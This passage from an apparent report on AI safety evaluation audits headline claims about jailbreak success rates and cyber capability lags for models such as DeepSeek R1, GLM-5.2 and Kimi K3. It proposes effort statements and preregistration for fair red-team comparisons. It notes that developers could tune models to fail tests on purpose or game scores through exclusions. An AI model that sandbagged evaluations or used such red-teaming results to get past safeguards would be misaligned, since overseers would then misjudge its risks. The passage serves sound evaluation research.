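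A lag in months can also make a large capability gap sound small. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months in cyber, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, which was released two months before GLM-5.2. Leading models had improved unusually fast in April 2026, after the release of the model that GLM-5.2 matched. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

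Reports that repeat the estimate tend to drop these qualifications. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gave the range of four to seven months and mentioned cyber in its first sentence, but not in its headline. It did not mention the missing elicitation. The estimate also became outdated quickly. Within a week, Axios was describing GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as US models.

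### Which headlines hold up

Most of the rankings hold up in the audit, but many of the ratios and lags in months do not. Unequal elicitation effort is rarely the only problem. CSIS reversed a number, Lutnick generalized from the best American models to all American models, and the Kimi K3 chart extends a result from one kind of cyber work to cyber in general.

| Headline | Verdict | What the evidence supports |
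| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks always succeeded on R1 and 26% of the time on o1-preview (Cisco) | Stands | R1 was easier to break with one cheap automated attack |
| GPT-4o blocked 86% of harmful prompts (CSIS) | Wrong | Attacks on GPT-4o apparently succeeded 86% of the time |
| Criminals are 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek (CSIS) | Cannot be judged | A red-teaming test found more harmful output from R1 |
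| DeepSeek's most secure model is 12 times more likely to be hijacked (NIST) | Direction probably stands; size cannot be judged | The ratio depends on the choice of attacks and the number of tries |
| DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, US models with 8% (NIST) | Needs rewording | The figures apply to a common jailbreak, not to a skilled attacker |
| American AI dominates (Lutnick) | Needs rewording | The best US models led clearly in cyber and software, but gpt-oss trailed V3.1 on six of eight benchmarks |
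| V4 Pro is eight months behind (CAISI) | Ranking stands; lag needs rewording | V4 was behind on CAISI's benchmarks, by perhaps five months or more |
| GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models (CAISI's summary) | Stands as worded | The tailored attacks covered only one scenario type |
| Kimi K3 is significantly below the frontier in cyber (UK AISI and CAISI) | Stands for the two tests; overall position cannot be judged | K3 was well behind in exploit development and one simulated network attack |
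| Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in cyber (UK AISI) | Needs rewording | The range fits GLM-5.2, but V4 Pro was further behind on the network attack |

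## Reporting effort and wording the conclusion

Many doubts about the headline comparisons arise because the testers did not say how hard they worked on each system. Some rules and standards now call for part of that information. But they mostly cover how to elicit one model well, so a developer can follow them closely and still publish an unequal comparison.

### What existing rules and standards ask for

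Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, asks for state-of-the-art elicitation. Developers have to match the elicitation skills of likely misusers, and the tools and scaffolds that people will probably use with the model. They should give their testers adequate access, staff, computing power and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and what resources the testers had, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

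These duties apply to one model at a time, but the code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models involves a comparison. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model if, among other conditions, the model scores no more than negligibly higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks. The developer has to run the benchmarks to the code's general standard and allow for measurement error, but the rule doesn't require equal effort on both models. As with exemptions based on a rival's model, a developer could therefore meet the condition by testing the new model less thoroughly than the reference model.

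In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers how clearly a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. At a minimum, a report must state which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active and which elicitation methods they tried. To earn full credit, it must also describe how rigorously they tried to get past the safeguards, for example by giving the hours they spent, and state the limits on tokens or running time.

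STREAM deals with unequal effort more directly in comparisons with human experts, where the report should state how long the experts had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly elicited experts would set too low a baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the report compares the model with another model instead, full credit requires a description of the main uncertainties, but not specifically of how much effort the other model received. STREAM should require this too, because a rival model tested on default settings also sets too low a baseline.

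In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement. An evaluator comparing two models could make this declaration separately for each. If she can make it for one model but not the other, she knows that the elicitation was unequal.

The most relevant 2026 successor is the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network asks evaluators to record every change they make during tuning, including settings they later discard, along with the reason for each change and its effect on the results.

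| Document | What it asks about one model | What it asks about comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art elicitation, and a description of methods and resources | A safety margin when claiming that a model is similarly safe; no stated duty of equal effort |
| STREAM | Model version, active safeguards, methods and resource limits | The main uncertainties when the baseline is another model; no stated duty of equal effort |
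| METR's guidelines | Fixing easy failures, and declaring that no easy improvement is known | A check of the procedure on a reference model; no stated duty of equal effort |
| International Network's guidance | A log of every tuning round, and separate data for tuning | Identical scoring; standard prompts only where the purpose calls for them |

Developers don't always report even the effort they put into their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the EU code's elicitation requirement. It found relevant details for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The reported budgets differed. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. Anyone comparing the two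 companies' published scores would therefore be comparing those budgets as well as the models.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three unusually detailed reports against STREAM. None of the reports, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully described the elicitation. All three predate STREAM, so they show how much developers disclosed voluntarily, not whether they would follow a standard.

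Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and justify them to outside experts. Regulators could halt development if the justification was too weak. Under such a rule, a developer that ranked its model against a rival would also have to justify assuming that both scores understated the models' capabilities by about the same amount.

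### An effort statement for each comparison

With every comparison, testers can publish an effort statement, a short table of the elicitation effort each system received. The example below is for an invented test of two public AI products, Alder and Birch. The testers wanted to know how often a skilled amateur could get harmful cyber help from each product. They tuned their attacks on practice requests, then tried each of 100 new requests 50 times. They had also worked on Birch the year before.

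| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert hours | 40 | 40, plus 25 last year |
| Tuning rounds | 6 | 6, plus 3 last year |
| Source of the first prompts | Last year's work on Birch | Last year's work on Birch |
| Practice tries | 900 | 900, plus 450 last year |
| Scored tries | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens this year | 23.6 million | 17.7 million |
| Model costs this year | $236 | $106 |
| Access | Public interface | Public interface |
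| Safeguards | All on | All on |
| Stopping rule, fixed in advance | Six rounds of tuning | Six rounds of tuning |
| Gain from the last round, on practice requests | 5 points | 1 point |
| Exclusions | 2 harmless requests removed; 14 crashed tries rerun | The same 2 requests removed; 52 crashed tries rerun |
| Success with 1 try per request | 4% | 6% |
| Success with 10 tries | 19% | 13% |
| Success with 50 tries | 42% | 21% |

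Birch received more total effort, and the first prompts came from earlier work on Birch, which would both tend to make Birch look worse. Even so, with 50 tries per request, Alder gave harmful help on twice as many requests as Birch. The last round of tuning also raised Alder's rate of harmful help more than Birch's, so further work would probably have widened the gap. The 21-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

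If the two sets of scores had been reversed, the testers could not have drawn such a firm conclusion, because their extra work on Birch might have explained some or all of its higher rate.

The statement gives both tokens and money because Alder's answers were longer and its provider charged more. The same number of tries therefore cost more than twice as much on Alder. A reader who cares about an attacker's spending can use the cost row to adjust the comparison.

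Exclusions need their own row because testers can use them to change a score without changing the attack. METR advises that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower a model's total score, and treats a large drop as evidence of gaming. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also warns of the opposite error, in which evaluators overestimate a model by treating real failures as easily fixed ones. Testers comparing systems can report each system's score before and after exclusions, so that readers can see whether these decisions changed the gap.

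The table is a summary, so other people will need the logs to check it. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs, with the model version, the provider and all the settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Without those labels, a reader can't tell how many of the recorded runs were used for tuning.

Most of the rows are totals, such as 40 hours of testing, which would not enable anyone to jailbreak a product. Developers may still object that publishing this information helps attackers. Where details are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

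Attackers could still use the scores to learn which product is easier to break. Testers can reduce that risk by waiting to publish until the developer has had time to fix the weakness. The EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, usefully limits how long a developer can delay publication when outside evaluators get special access to a released model. The limit is 30 business days, unless there is an exceptional reason such as a material increase in risk.

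### Matching the wording to the evidence

Testers can nearly always defend what Chouldechova and colleagues call a descriptive statement, such as a success rate in one test. How well they can defend a broader claim, such as "Birch is safer", depends on the elicitation effort each system received.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Both systems faced the same attacker and budget, and the gap is too large to be chance | "A was more vulnerable than B to these attacks at this budget" |
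| The less-tested model scored as high as the other or higher | "B is at least as capable as A on these tasks" |
| The better-tested model scored higher, but more work on the other could plausibly close the gap | "A scored higher, but we tested B less and cannot rank them" |
| Both systems received equal effort, and the gap could be chance | "We found no clear difference on this test" |
| The scores measure different things | "The scores are not comparable, because..." |

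Suppose B scores 62 after 20 hours of elicitation and A scores 60 after 80 hours. B's ability is probably at least 62, but A's could also be above 60. Calling B "at least as capable as" A therefore assumes that A has no more left to gain from further elicitation than B does. That is usually a fair assumption after four times as much work on A, but it would be wrong if the testers had run A in a scaffold that suited it badly.

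Two models that show "no clear difference" on a test may still differ in ability. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show the difference. An accurate report of the first result would have said that the two models scored the same on the single-choice version.

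Readers can easily mistake "not comparable" for "about the same", so the report should always give the reason. Testers might write, "The scores are not comparable, because we counted partial answers as successes for A but not for B." A reader then knows what would have to change to make the scores comparable.

Now suppose a company took the invented test and announced: "Independent testing proves that Birch is twice as safe as Alder." The ratio of two holds only at 50 tries per request. With a single try, Birch did slightly worse. The test also covered only harmful cyber requests, and only one kind of attacker. A sentence that the evidence supports would be longer:

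"In March, testers spent 40 hours attacking each public product. With 50 tries per request, Alder gave harmful cyber help on 42% of requests and Birch on 21%. With one try, the rates were 4% for Alder and 6% for Birch. The testers had also spent 25 hours on Birch the year before."

If there is room for only one line, "Alder was more vulnerable than Birch to repeated jailbreak attempts in a 40-hour test" is still accurate. The budget belongs in the same sentence as the result because people who repeat a finding often drop the sentences around it. A ratio such as NIST's "12 times" also means little without the number of attempts.

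A conclusion can report that "testers did not break Birch in 40 hours," but no test can show that "Birch cannot be broken." The date of the test also matters, because a provider can change a product's filters overnight.

### Agreeing on the procedure in advance

Testers who see early scores may be tempted to keep working on one system until the result looks right. They can prevent this by setting the budgets before they start. The International Network recommends preregistration, which means writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the new model begins. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues checked stated such results.

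Testers comparing systems should record whether they will hold inputs, resources, the attacker or exhaustion equal. They should also record each system's budget, the stopping rule and the size of gap that would count as a real difference. They can change the plan if something goes wrong, provided they report the change.

The most common objection will be cost. The EU code suggests a minimum of 20 business days per model, so one team would need at least eight weeks to test two models in turn. The International Network admits that nobody has yet settled which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

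Effort can be equal without being large, though. Ten hours on each system is enough to support a claim about ten hours of attack. If one system has already had more independent tries, the evaluator can match the budgets from the logs with almost no extra work. An evaluator who lacks the resources for either option can publish the scores without ranking the systems.

Developers should also be able to supply prompts, settings and a scaffold for their own models, by the same deadline. They know their models best, and the UK AI Security Institute says that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models. But a developer that wants its model to look harmless has a reason to supply weak settings for a test of dangerous capabilities. METR similarly warns that a developer could adjust a model to fail a test's specific tasks while keeping most of the model's underlying ability. Evaluators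 should also try their own settings, use whichever set performs better on practice tasks, and report who supplied it.

Some developers will refuse to share their best scaffolds because competitors could copy them. Such a developer could instead run the scaffold on its own servers while an outside observer checks the logs. STREAM already allows a third party to attest that elicitation was rigorous when the details are too sensitive to publish, and evaluators could extend this to commercial secrets. If the developer refuses that too, the evaluator can use the best public scaffold and limit the claim to what people outside the company could do with the model. For many misuse risks, that claim is more useful because most attackers won't have the private scaffold.

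Two developers can also exchange red teams. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models in 2025, but in a fuller exchange, both teams would attack both systems with the same budget. The invented results below illustrate why this would help.

| | Hours to break system A | Hours to break system B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team from A's developer | 4 | 9 |
| Team from B's developer | 12 | 5 |
| Average | 8 | 7 |

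Each team broke its own company's system first, presumably because it knew where to look. Either team's results alone would suggest that its own company's system was much easier to break. The averages across both teams are nearly equal because each system was familiar to one team and unfamiliar to the other. Averaging corrects for familiarity only if familiarity helps both teams about equally and both try equally hard. A team might try less hard to break its own employer's product, so an outside observer should watch the attacks on both systems.

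As a further check, METR suggests that an independent second team try to beat the first team's score significantly. In a comparison, that team should have the same budget for each model, or the replication will have the same flaw as the original. If it can retest only one model, it should choose the one that scored lower, because a large gain there could reverse the ranking.

METR also explains how a third party can review a test without rerunning it. The reviewer reads the transcripts of the final runs and checks that every failure has an explanation, and that the testers either tried to fix that kind of failure or had a good reason not to. For a comparison, one reviewer should read both models' transcripts, preferably without knowing which model produced each one.

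### Finding hazards and ranking systems

Many safety teams will say that effort should go where the danger is greatest rather than equally to every system. The EU code likewise calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and it directs developers to test more deeply when light tests, monitoring or serious incidents give them reason to.

Testing some models harder than others is a sound way to look for hazards. A jailbreak that testers find after 500 hours is real whether or not anyone spent 500 hours on a rival product, and the developer needs to know about it. A team with a limited budget would waste money by testing a weak model as thoroughly as one that might help someone build a weapon.

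A ranking is different because it also depends on what testers did not find, and they find less when they spend less time looking. Suppose the testers in the invented example spent another 300 hours attacking Alder and raised their success rate to 70%. Alder's developer should act on that result. But the testers did not spend an extra 300 hours on Birch, so its 21% can't be fairly compared with Alder's 70%. The ranking should still use 42% and 21%, which came from the planned comparison.

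The same organisation can both rank systems and investigate them in depth if it keeps the results apart. It can give every system the same modest budget and publish a ranking from that, then spend the rest of its money wherever the first results look worrying. It should list the deeper findings separately, with the hours spent on each system, and write "not tested" where nobody searched, because readers may take a blank space to mean that the system passed.
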